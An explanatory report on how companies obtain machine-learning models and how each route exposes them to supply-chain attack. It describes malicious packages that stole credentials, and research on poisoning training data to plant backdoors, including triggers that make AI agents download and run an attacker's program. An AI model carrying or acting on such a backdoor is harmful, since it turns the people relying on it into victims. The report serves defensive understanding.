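# How Companies Obtain Machine-Learning Models, and Which Routes Expose Them to Supply-Chain Attack

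## What a model consists of and what a supply-chain attack on it is

A machine-learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from numbers fitted to examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and carmakers use them to recognise road signs. Many companies now use large language models, which produce text, to answer customers or write code. A company can obtain a model in four ways: train one, adapt one that someone else released, call one over a network, or buy software that contains one. Each route relies to some degree on other people's work, and an attacker who tampers with that work may reach the company without having to breach its own defences. How much the choice of route matters depends first on what the company receives from others.

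### The parts of a model

Weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does, make up nearly all of its size. A language model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes. To run, a model also needs architecture code, which specifies what arithmetic to perform on an input and in what order, and a configuration, a short file of settings such as the number of layers. The download often refers to architecture code in a public library, but some publishers include their own.

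A language model also needs a tokenizer and a chat template. The tokenizer cuts text into short pieces, called tokens, and gives each one a number, because the model's arithmetic works only on numbers. The chat template is a small script that arranges a conversation into a single string, in the layout the developer used to train the model. It adds markers for each speaker and sometimes standing instructions. There may also be an adapter, a comparatively small file of extra weights that changes a larger model's behaviour. A road-sign classifier does not need a tokenizer or a chat template, but it usually comes with code that resizes and crops the images.

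When a customer types a question, the chat template wraps it in markers and instructions, the tokenizer turns the result into numbers, and the architecture code combines those numbers with the weights (and the adapter, if there is one) to score every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. A change at any of these steps can change the answer, so a file of a few kilobytes can matter as much as gigabytes of weights. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques that the American non-profit MITRE still updates, lists chat templates, tokenizer metadata and configuration among the things that can make a model unsafe.

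A company that calls a model over a network sends text and gets text back. It receives none of these files, because the provider keeps them and runs the model.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

If x is an input, θ is all the weights together and f is the architecture, then the model's output is f(x; θ). Training is the search for a good θ. The developer starts with random weights, runs examples through the model, measures how wrong the outputs are, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. Developers working at that scale scrape much of their data from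 the internet, so it comes from people they don't know.

Fine-tuning continues training from a θ that already works, using a smaller set of examples from the task at hand. A law firm might fine-tune a general language model on contracts. Whoever trained the original model has then shaped most of the firm's final model.

Inference is the use of the finished model to compute an output from a new x, with θ fixed. Vassilev and colleagues likewise divide attacks into those on the training stage and those on inference after deployment. Tampering during training changes θ, and every copy of the weights includes the change. Someone who alters the chat template or the server that runs the model interferes at inference and can leave θ unchanged.

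### What counts as a supply-chain attack

CISA (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, describes a software supply-chain attack as one in which an attacker gets into a software vendor's network and plants malicious code in the product before the vendor sends it to customers. Its alert uses SolarWinds, a maker of IT management software, as the example. The customers then install the malicious code themselves, as part of a product from a firm they trust.

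ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counts an incident as a supply-chain attack only if it includes at least two attacks, one on a supplier and another that uses the supplier to attack a customer. ENISA chose this strict definition because it was counting incidents (it accepted 24 between January 2020 and early July 2021) and worried that loose labelling would distort the trend. The cases it excluded include three in which somebody uploaded malicious packages to a public software repository. ENISA saw no attack on a supplier in these cases because nobody had altered an existing package or broken into the repository.

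This test seems too narrow for models. Anyone can open an account on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face from which companies download models, and upload something harmful. The uploader hasn't broken into anything, but a company that downloads the file is in much the same position as a SolarWinds customer. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise*, an entry in its general catalogue of attacks, covers this case because it includes any manipulation of a product or its delivery before the final consumer receives it. Vassilev and colleagues also list maliciously designed models under supply-chain attacks. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), an older taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, has separate entries for an attacker who compromises a model on its way to the downloader and for a dishonest provider who plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that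 appears only when a particular trigger is present. That distinction matters much more to an investigator than to the company that has loaded the file.

So the broad definition is more useful. It defines a supply-chain attack as one that reaches a company by first compromising a supplier or something a supplier delivers. A hub is a supplier in this sense, and a poisoned upload compromises what the hub delivers. The drawback of the broad definition is that different bodies' counts of supply-chain attacks may not be comparable.

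Even the broad definition leaves out a good deal. A user who prompts a finished chatbot to break its rules is not attacking a supply chain, because nobody tampered with the model beforehand. Vassilev and colleagues call this a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user and works through ordinary queries. Hidden instructions in a web page that the model reads while serving an innocent user are a harder case, which they call indirect prompt injection. But if the hostile text comes from a tool that the company connected to its model, MITRE treats the tool as a compromised part of the supply chain. That seems right, since the company chose the tool and relies on whoever maintains it.

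Theft of a model harms its owner but not the owner's customers, whose results stay the same. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe researchers who reconstructed a credit-risk model on the BigML platform with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. A thief who has broken into the supplier's systems could also alter what is stored there, which would be a supply-chain attack on the customers.

A supplier can also fail without being attacked, as when a provider's servers go down and every product that depends on them stops. NIST's fact sheet *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management* groups adversarial threats such as tampering with non-adversarial ones such as poor quality and natural disasters. That grouping suits continuity planning, which requires a fallback in either case. For security the difference matters, because an outage is easy to notice, while a competent attacker tries to stay hidden.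 An attack that exploits a supplier's unintentional flaw is also not necessarily a supply-chain attack. ENISA gives the example of Centreon, a maker of IT monitoring software. Attackers spent three years getting into its customers' systems through outdated installations, but they never compromised Centreon itself.

### Exposure, vulnerability and incident

A company is exposed when a party outside its control could harm it, either by altering what it supplies or by being compromised by an attacker. A company can be exposed for years without being attacked. NIST's glossary entry *Exposure* defines the term similarly but more generally, as the extent to which an organisation is subject to a risk. NIST's definition of *cybersecurity risks throughout the supply chain* is closer to this meaning, and covers the potential for harm that arises from suppliers, their supply chains, and their products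 or services.

Related terms are easy to confuse, and official definitions do not always help. NIST's entry for *vulnerability* collects well over a dozen definitions, one of which lists "exposure" as a kind of vulnerability. Most define a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody could exploit or trigger. NIST defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or potentially jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information.

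Suppose a company's fraud detector fetches a new model from a vendor every month. The company is exposed from the first month, however good the vendor's security, because the vendor decides what arrives. If the program that opens the file will run any code inside it, the program has a vulnerability. The arrival of a tampered file is an incident, arguably even if nobody opens it, since NIST's definition includes potential harm. Fixing the program removes the vulnerability and reduces the exposure, because a bad file can then do less, but the company remains exposed as long as it takes models from the vendor. A company can be exposed without having had an incident, so a clean record is only weak evidence that its exposure is small.

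### Attacks on the model and attacks on what comes with it

A supply-chain attack can change how the model behaves, or it can leave the behaviour unchanged and use the model's delivery to reach the company's computers, passwords, access keys and accounts. MITRE makes a similar distinction between two possible results of loading an unsafe artifact, malicious AI behaviour and code execution on the host machine.

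*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a case of each. The first is a 2017 laboratory demonstration in which Gu and colleagues added images with a hidden trigger to the training data of a road-sign classifier. The resulting model handled ordinary signs normally but classified a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. The fault was in what the model had learned, and the weights contained no malicious program that a virus scanner could have found.

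The second case happened in the last week of December 2022 and involved PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models. Its nightly test version depended on a package named torchtriton, which the PyTorch project kept in its own package index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index for Python software. When the standard installer found the name in both places, it used the public index, so people who installed the test version got the attacker's package. The package collected usernames, environment variables (where programmers often keep passwords and access keys) and files from the user's home directory, and sent them out. The attack was aimed at stealing data rather than at the models these people were building.

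A single company could have suffered both attacks. A firm that makes driver-assistance software might download a ready-made sign classifier and adapt it with the nightly version of PyTorch. It would not have discovered the stolen keys by testing the classifier on thousands of ordinary road signs, or the yellow square by inspecting its packages, however carefully. Torchtriton may not count as a supply-chain attack under ENISA's strict test, because the attacker broke into neither index, but MITRE cites it as an example of one.

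The division is not exact. An attacker who rewrites the chat template, which comes with the weights, can change the model's answers without changing any weights. Tampering that changes the model's answers is an attack on the model, whichever file the attacker edited.

### The components of the supply chain

In March 2026 the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on the supply chains of AI systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) had first published it in October 2025. The guidance lists six components that a vendor or service provider may have to source or manage. NCSC New Zealand's version, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists five because it combines infrastructure and hardware.

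| Component | What it covers | One way an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which a model learns | Corrupting the labels that an outside labelling service produces |
| Model | The weights and the files packaged with them | Planting a backdoor |
| Software | Frameworks, libraries and tools for training and running models | Hiding malware in a library, as happened in 2024 with one that installed a cryptocurrency miner |
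| Infrastructure | The servers, storage and networks on which the system runs | Overwriting a stored software image that the company's servers load automatically |
| Hardware | Processors and AI accelerators, with their drivers and firmware | Tampering with the firmware |
| Third-party services | Anything a provider runs for the company, from data storage to a whole AI system | Breaking into the provider and moving on to its customers |

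Some rows have stronger evidence than others. MITRE grades each technique by maturity, and it grades supply-chain attacks through data, software and models as "realized", meaning that attackers have used them in real attacks. It grades attacks through hardware as only "feasible".

Each component is part of more than one route. A company that trains its own model has to find the data, software and machines itself, while a company that calls somebody else's model depends on the same things but never sees them, because they come bundled in a third-party service.

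### Three questions to ask of any route

A list of components shows where tampering could happen. To compare one route with another, a company also needs to ask:

1. Who upstream could make a change?
2. What would the change reach?
3. Could the company notice before the change does harm?

People outside the firms a company has contracts with can often tamper with its models or the software they depend on. In the torchtriton case, anyone able to upload a package to the public index could do so. The people who trained a downloaded sign classifier could have tampered with it, as could the people who supplied their data and anyone who has been able to replace the file since. Suppliers also have their own suppliers, sometimes called fourth parties, with whom the company has no agreement.

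The damage a malicious change can do depends on the company as much as on the attacker. Malicious code can access whatever the account running it can access, which on a programmer's laptop may include the keys to production systems. Altered behaviour can affect whatever relies on the model's outputs. Misreading a stop sign matters far more in a program that controls a car's brakes than in one that sorts photographs for a human to check.

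The third question is usually the hardest. A backdoored model passes ordinary accuracy tests because it behaves normally until the trigger appears. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm that a download matches what the publisher released. It cannot detect changes made before publication, a limit the Australian Signals Directorate points out for training data. A company also cannot count on its supplier to explain what went wrong. In about two thirds of the attacks that ENISA analysed, the supplier either did not know how the attacker had got in or did not disclose it.

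## Four ways a company comes to use a model

When a company uses a model, what it receives from outside depends mainly on who set the weights and where the model runs, meaning on whose machines and in whose product. A bank, for example, might use four models. The first is a fraud detector that its analysts trained on the bank's own card transactions. The second is a support assistant, which the bank made by fine-tuning an open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone may download) on past conversations with customers. For the third, the bank's programmers wrote a document summariser that sends contracts to a model provider and gets summaries back. The fourth is inside a hiring tool that the personnel department bought to rank applicants.

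### The definitions

| Route | Who set the weights | Where the model runs | The bank's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house training | The company, from a random start | On machines the company controls, in its own product | Fraud detector |
| Derivation | Someone else, usually with later changes by the company | On machines the company controls, in its own product | Support assistant |
| API call | The provider, or a developer whose model the provider serves | On the provider's machines, at the request of the company's own software | Document summariser |
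| Third-party software | The software vendor or one of its suppliers, as a rule | In the vendor's product, on anybody's machines | Hiring tool |

In-house training produces an in-house model, and derivation produces a derived model. A hosted model is one that the company calls over a network through an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. An embedded model is one that arrives inside purchased software.

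Which route a company is using depends more on who controls the machines than on who owns them. If the bank rents cloud servers to train its fraud detector, it is still training in-house, because it decides what software and weights go on the servers. If it sends documents to a model that the same cloud company runs, it is making an API call, even if both jobs run in the same building.

The route depends first on who wrote the software that uses the model. If a vendor wrote the software, the route is third-party software, wherever the model runs. The hiring tool's vendor might install the model inside the bank's network or run it elsewhere, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, points out that a compromised third-party model threatens the customer in both cases. If the company wrote the software itself, the route depends on whether the company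 holds a copy of the model's weights. If it doesn't, the route is an API call. If it does, the route is in-house training when the company trained those weights from random numbers, and derivation otherwise.

Under this scheme, derivation also covers a company that downloads a model and runs it unchanged. Strictly speaking, the company has derived nothing, but it receives the same files from the same people as a company that fine-tunes the model. A public chatbot that an employee types questions into fits loosely under third-party software, because the vendor wrote the product, even though the employee uses it for its model rather than for some other purpose.

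### The trouble with "proprietary"

Many people would call both the bank's fraud detector and the model behind the summariser "proprietary", but the word has a different meaning in each case. It can mean that the company built the model itself. *Understanding Your AI Security Scope*, an unsigned online guide for businesses, uses it this way when it gives a "proprietary fraud detection" engine built in-house as an example of a model that a company trains from scratch. It can also mean that the vendor keeps the model closed, as in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which contrasts the "closed proprietary models" of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the open-weight models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

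An outsider would have to break into the bank to replace the fraud detector's weights, but could tamper with the data or libraries used to train it. The summariser's provider can replace that model's weights at any time, and the bank cannot examine them before or after the change. Both models are proprietary, so a security team that tells the bank's board "we only use proprietary models" tells it almost nothing about who could tamper with them.

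The word "proprietary" is even less useful for the support assistant. The bank may legally keep its altered weights secret, which makes the assistant proprietary in an ordinary commercial sense, but most of what those weights contain came from the original developer. "In-house" and "hosted" avoid this confusion because "in-house" depends on who trained the model and "hosted" depends on whose machines run it.

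### Two other classifications

*A typology of the machine learning value chain*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, divides the same subject into seven approaches. It aims to help legislators work out which organisation should answer for a model's decisions when several contributed to the model. Two of the seven match routes in this report quite closely. Internal deployment corresponds to in-house training, and model fine-tuning corresponds to derivation.

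Brookings uses the term "restricted model access" for both an API and closed software with a trained model inside, because in both cases the client can only put data in and get results out. The bank's summariser and hiring tool would therefore belong to the same category. That grouping makes sense when asking whether the bank can explain a decision, but it leaves out a difference that matters for supply-chain attack. The hiring tool brings in a software vendor as well as a model. The vendor's code handles the applicants' records, and an attacker could target that code without touching the model.

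Brookings also makes distinctions that the four routes do not:

- **Contracted models.** A contractor builds a custom model for one client, and the Brookings example happens to be fraud detection for a bank. If a contractor had trained the bank's fraud detector, the model would count as derivation here, since the bank would be running weights that an outsider set. It is an unusual case of derivation, because the bank could dictate the data and demand to see the code.
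- **Software that trains on the client's data.** US colleges buy software for setting tuition fees that contains training code but no trained model. Each college adds its own data and the software fits the weights. The vendor never sees the data or the resulting model, and the college usually can't inspect the code. Brookings considers this riskier than restricted access, because neither side can examine the whole. Here it counts as third-party software.
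- **Online learning.** Some products go on adjusting their weights in use, as the voice recognition in Amazon's Alexa does. The people who supply inputs then have some influence over the weights after the sale.
- **Model integration.** Exam-proctoring software may combine models for video, audio and text from several developers. Under the four routes these are several embedded models in one product, and each has its own history.

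The tuition software probably best shows why it isn't enough to ask who set the weights. The college supplied every example, but the vendor's code determined what happened to them. Asking whose product the model runs in is more useful in this case, so the sorting starts with that question.

*Securing generative AI*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, introduced a classification for security teams called the Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix. It has five "scopes", ordered by how much the customer owns. Consumer and enterprise apps count as buying, and applications built on pre-trained, fine-tuned or self-trained models count as building. A team finds its scope and looks up what to prioritise in areas such as legal review, access controls and resilience.

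AWS separates public chatbots from enterprise applications, where the company has a business relationship with the vendor. This report treats both as one route. The relationship greatly affects what the vendor may do with the company's data, but it probably has much less effect on whether an attacker could tamper with the model. In another post, AWS divides control the same way for both, with the customer controlling its data and the provider controlling the application, the model and the training data.

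The fine-tuned scope is harder to use for supply-chain questions because it includes both models that the customer holds and models that it doesn't. AWS's example in the original post is a marketing application whose builders access the foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) through an API. In slides for a NIST workshop, AWS (2024) put customised models on Bedrock, its service for calling hosted models, in the same scope as SageMaker JumpStart, which lets customers deploy and fine-tune open-weight models in their own cloud accounts. The current version, AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, has a new example, a model that summarises patient records, but doesn't specify who holds the weights. This matters because a company that downloads weights has to worry about what is in the files, whereas one that fine-tunes through an API has no files to inspect but is exposed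 to any changes the provider makes to the model.

A company that trains its own model, at the top of the scale, can still be exposed to supply-chain attack. The torchtriton attack came through software that people use to train their own models, and Guy Carpenter reports at least 2,300 malicious downloads. AWS writes of a self-trained model that "You own every aspect of the model," which may be right about intellectual property but doesn't describe the company's exposure to attack.

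### Hard cases

The bank's support assistant is a derived model because its training did not start from random numbers. The bank fine-tuned an existing model, and that model's developer could have planted something in it that the fine-tuning left in place. This is true even though the bank used private data that no competitor has, and its press office may well describe the assistant as "our own AI model". The private data affects who can copy the assistant, but the bank still started with weights that another developer trained.

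Suppose the bank then no longer wants to run the assistant itself and switches to the original open-weight model on a cloud company's service. AWS's slides, for example, list Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and Anthropic's closed Claude among the models that Bedrock hosts. Using either one is an API call, because the copy that answers belongs to AWS. With an open-weight model, the bank can also download the published version and compare its answers with the service's. Matching answers would be some reassurance, but they would not prove that the cloud company serves exactly the published weights.

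Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading examples through the API. Brookings concedes that this blurs the line between restricted access and fine-tuning. It is better to treat it as an API call, because although the bank's examples help set the weights, the provider runs the training, keeps the result and could alter it later. The bank does take on the extra risk that somebody has tampered with the examples it uploads.

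Vendors of some applications ask the customer for its own API key, a secret code the model provider uses to identify which account to bill. If the hiring tool worked this way, the bank would have its own agreement with the model provider and might be able to see the tool's usage on its bill. The route would still be third-party software, because the vendor's code would generate the prompts, control what happens to the answers, and possibly select the model. Sharing the key also adds some exposure, because an attacker who compromised the tool could steal the key and run up charges on the bank's account, or do more damage if the key also gives access to anything else.

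The definitions fit least well when a company trains a model on another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Say the bank collects a million answers from a hosted model and trains a small model on them. If the small model started from random numbers, it is in-house, and the hosted model's provider is a supplier of training data. If it started from downloaded weights, it is derived, and two outside developers have shaped it. In the random-start case, the "in-house" label is correct but could easily mislead the bank into believing that it has nobody else's model in its supply chain, even though it trained its own model to imitate one.

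### Suppliers two levels up

The table lists plausible suppliers for each of the bank's models, but it is far from complete. For example, it omits the ordinary software libraries that all of the bank's own programs rely on.

| The bank's model | Direct suppliers | Their suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detector | Maintainers of the training library; the company that rents out the servers; a firm that sells records of known fraud | Authors of the packages that the library needs; makers of the processors; the shops and banks that report fraud to the data firm |
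| Support assistant | Developer of the open-weight model; the model hub | People who wrote or labelled the developer's training data; the hub's cloud company |
| Document summariser | Model provider | The provider's cloud company; firms that label its training data |
| Hiring tool | Software vendor | The model provider that the vendor calls; the vendor's cloud company |

The hiring tool is the clearest example of one route involving others. The bank obtained it as third-party software. The vendor may use a model through an API, in which case the provider trained the model in-house with libraries and data from other outside suppliers. Or the vendor may have fine-tuned an open-weight model, in which case the tool depends on a hub and an unknown number of earlier developers. The bank's staff would see the same screen either way. A full description of a company's exposure therefore has to include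 the routes its suppliers took as well as its own.

A customer's contractual protection tends not to extend to the foundation model behind a vendor's product. Loeb & Loeb's *Key Considerations for Multi-Vendor AI Solutions*, a law firm's note for customers, warns that vendors often depend on foundation models they do not fully control. A vendor may agree to correct errors in its own components but disclaim responsibility for the foundation model's output. The customer's right to audit frequently does not cover the model's provider. That provider is a fourth party to the bank here, whereas with the summariser it would be a direct supplier that the bank could at least question.

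The same supplier can also appear in several rows. Among the traditional financial institutions that answered the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 64% used OpenAI's models and 47% used Google's. For cloud services, 43% used Microsoft's Azure and 29% used Amazon's AWS. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell both cloud services and models. If the bank trains its fraud detector on Azure and the hiring tool's vendor also runs on Azure, one break-in at Microsoft could affect both models, even though the bank obtained them by different routes. Using different routes would then spread the bank's risk less than it might expect.

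### How common each route is

Surveys consistently show that most companies use models that someone else trained. They give much less information about which of the four routes those companies took, because their questions use different categories.

The broadest recent figures for finance come from the Cambridge survey, which covers 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions. Of these, 352 are financial firms and the rest are AI vendors and regulators. Among the financial firms, 63% have internal workflows built on external foundation models, which could mean calling a model over an API or downloading one. The figures for individual developers do not show which route firms take either. Meta's models, which were mostly open-weight at the time of the survey, were in use at 20% of the firms and DeepSeek's at 15%, but a firm can use both through another company's service without holding the weights.

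*AI Adoption Research*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), came closer to asking about routes. Between February and May 2025, interviewers telephoned 3,500 British businesses with at least five employees and asked those that used AI how they had adopted each technology.

| Technology | Developed in-house | Bought ready to use | Outsourced development |
|---|---|---|---|
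| Language processing and text generation (598 firms) | 14% | 71% | 9% |
| Machine learning (169 firms) | 24% | 55% | 14% |

The difference between the rows is plausible, since a firm can train a useful fraud detector or sales forecast on its own records, but very few could train a large language model. However, "developed in-house" included adapting existing software, so it mixes in-house training with derivation and possibly with programs that only call an API. The 24% is therefore better read as a loose upper limit on in-house training among these firms than as an estimate. The outsourced share is the closest figure to a count of Brookings' contracted models.

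Figures from 2026 show the same pattern. In June, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from around 12% in late 2023. Free-to-use software was the most common way to adopt AI in manufacturing, retail and hospitality, while purchased software was the most common in construction and in information and communication. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) used a British Chambers of Commerce survey of nearly 700 small and medium-sized firms. Over half of the firms used AI, mostly through widely available tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and around one in ten had a bespoke system. "Bespoke" could describe any of the bank's first three models, or a system that a contractor built.

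*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that third-party implementations made up a third of all AI use cases at UK financial firms, up from 17% in 2022. The two regulators repeated the survey for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). According to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), the new survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, roughly the ones that matter most to a firm. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier two, which covered all AI use cases.

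None of this evidence gives a reliable figure for derivation, for training from random initialization, or for API calls separately from finished products. Embedded models are probably the hardest to count, because a company can only report the ones it knows about. DSIT's interviewers found that firms already using AI were often unclear about which technologies their tools used, and DSIT acknowledges that its survey cannot capture AI that staff use without telling their employer. The gap between actual and reported use may be large, since ONS found that 55% of working people in Great Britain used AI for work or education in mid-2026, while 35% of businesses reported using any.

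## Models trained in-house

The fraud detector looks like the safest of the bank's four models, because it contains nobody else's. The argument that such a model has no exposure to supply-chain attack goes like this:

1. A supply-chain attack has to go through a supplier.
2. The company set the model's weights itself.
3. So there is no supplier for an attacker to compromise.

Training a model in-house rules out some kinds of exposure to supply-chain attack. The company can't inherit a backdoor from an earlier developer's weights, and no provider can replace the model without the company's knowledge. Anyone who wants to edit the finished weights directly has to break into the company.

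A company that trains its own model can still be exposed to supply-chain attack, because it rarely produces everything that training requires. Training depends on examples, their labels, the software that adjusts the weights, and the hardware that runs the calculation. Anyone who can change one of these may be able to change the model or steal from the company building it.

### Poisoned data

Data poisoning is tampering with the examples from which a model learns. An attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor this way would need several things to go right:

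1. The attacker writes examples in which a trigger, such as an unusual word, always comes just before the behaviour the attacker wants.
2. The attacker puts them where the company is likely to collect data, for instance on public web pages.
3. Some of them get through the company's collection and filtering.
4. During training, each poisoned example adjusts the weights slightly, as any other example does, until the model has learned to connect the trigger with the behaviour.
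5. After the model is in use, somebody gives it an input that contains the trigger.

A few bad examples can affect a model even when the training set is huge, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger and so does little to teach the model a different response to it.

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much it helps to dilute poisoned documents with clean text (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260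 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, roughly a measure of how improbable the output is. Text was already noticeably damaged at a rise of 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger.

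Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for this model. If an attack's success depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the data, larger models are easier targets, because their larger training sets give an attacker more places to insert poisoned documents.

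The result has important limits. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is more of a nuisance than a danger. The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In a side experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The team also put the poisoned documents directly into the training set. Anthropic points out that getting text included is the main obstacle for a real attacker, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

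*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely text posted in website comments is to enter a training set. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several open training sets. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. When the researchers replaced these comments with poison, 71.9% of it survived when the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of what survived then passed the filters of one open training set. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

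An attacker might well need more than 250 comments, because the planted comments averaged under 38 words, while the documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues also simulated the posting instead of trying it on real sites, whose spam defences could lower an attacker's odds. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison, but about two thirds of planted false claims came through.

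Poisoned training data can make a model favour one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. In one experiment, when 0.1% of the training tokens were poison, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The effect faded more in large models than in small ones.

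Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found instead that larger models were more vulnerable. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, some of which were poisoned to link file paths containing the word "anthropic" with a command to download and run an attacker's program. They then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest, which had 0.6 billion weights.

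The most effective poison was ordinary technical prose that stated the link as fact. Poisoned sample conversations, which would be easier to filter out, worked on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest agent.

The results may differ partly because a mild preference between brands is easier to overwrite than a fixed command tied to a specific cue. Neither team tested models close to the size of the leading commercial ones, so the trend for those is still uncertain. The evidence is clearer that the 250-document figure doesn't apply to dangerous agents. Hu and colleagues' full dose was about 500,000 documents. They tried smaller doses with a different trigger, a string of rare characters, which worked on 20% of prompts at the full dose. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, it worked on 1.4%.

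### Text that nobody sold

A company that trains on web text has no contract with the people who wrote it and usually hasn't bought the text from anyone, so poisoned web text may not count as a supply-chain attack. Under ENISA's strict test it mostly doesn't, because an attacker can poison the text by posting a comment, without attacking a supplier.

Under the broader definition, the answer depends partly on how the company gets its text. If it downloads a ready-made collection such as FineWeb, which Hu and colleagues used, the publisher, like a model hub, is a supplier even though it charges nothing, and the poisoned page is part of what it delivers.

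Many image collections consist of a list of web addresses with captions, and each company downloads the images itself. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined an attack in which someone buys expired domains from such a list and puts different images at the same addresses. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, gives a cost of about $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images. The publisher's list would be unchanged, but a company that used it would receive about 40,000 of the attacker's images. A checksum for each image, recorded when the publisher made the list, would reveal the swap.

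The label "supply-chain attack" fits less well when a company runs its own crawler, because the website owners never agreed to supply anything. The company is still exposed, since outsiders can alter what goes into its model. NCSC New Zealand treats data poisoning as a supply-chain risk regardless of whether anyone paid for the data, and cites joint reporting that attackers are already poisoning training data. That approach seems more useful, but it makes anyone with a web page a potential supplier, so a company that trains on web text could never list all its suppliers.

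### Training software and hardware

Even a company that collects all its own data will almost certainly train with other people's software. The torchtriton attack of December 2022 is the best-known early case of attackers exploiting this dependence. The malicious package was available from 25 December until 30 December, the day the PyTorch project learned about it. The package copied up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, along with the user's keys for logging in to other machines. It hid the upload in encrypted requests of the kind computers use to look up internet addresses.

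The damage was limited because the stable version of PyTorch was unaffected and the malicious program ran only if the user's code explicitly loaded the package. To prevent a repeat of the attack, PyTorch renamed its dependency and registered a dummy package under the new name in the public index. According to Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, the person who created the malicious package said they had no malicious intent and had deleted the data.

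A more serious case in April 2026 involved PyTorch Lightning, a popular library that simplifies training with PyTorch. The malicious code was in releases of the library itself, so it could affect users who weren't running a test version and hadn't confused two packages with the same name. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory in a public vulnerability database, lists versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 as compromised. The maintainers told users to replace every password and key that might have leaked, and to rebuild affected machines from a clean state. They were still investigating the cause when they last updated the advisory on 12 May.

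Security Affairs' *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* reports that the hidden code, which Microsoft identified as a credential stealer, ran as soon as a developer's program loaded the library. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* notes technical similarities with several other attacks from the preceding weeks, including one on LiteLLM, a library for calling hosted models. A bank that had installed version 2.6.3 to train its fraud detector could have had its keys stolen, even if all its training data was genuine.

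Both attacks targeted credentials, but compromised software can also change what a model produces. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until they have a picture that fits the user's prompt. If x is the prompt and z is the starting noise, the picture is f(x, z; θ). In the simplest setting nothing else is random, so the same prompt and noise always produce the same picture.

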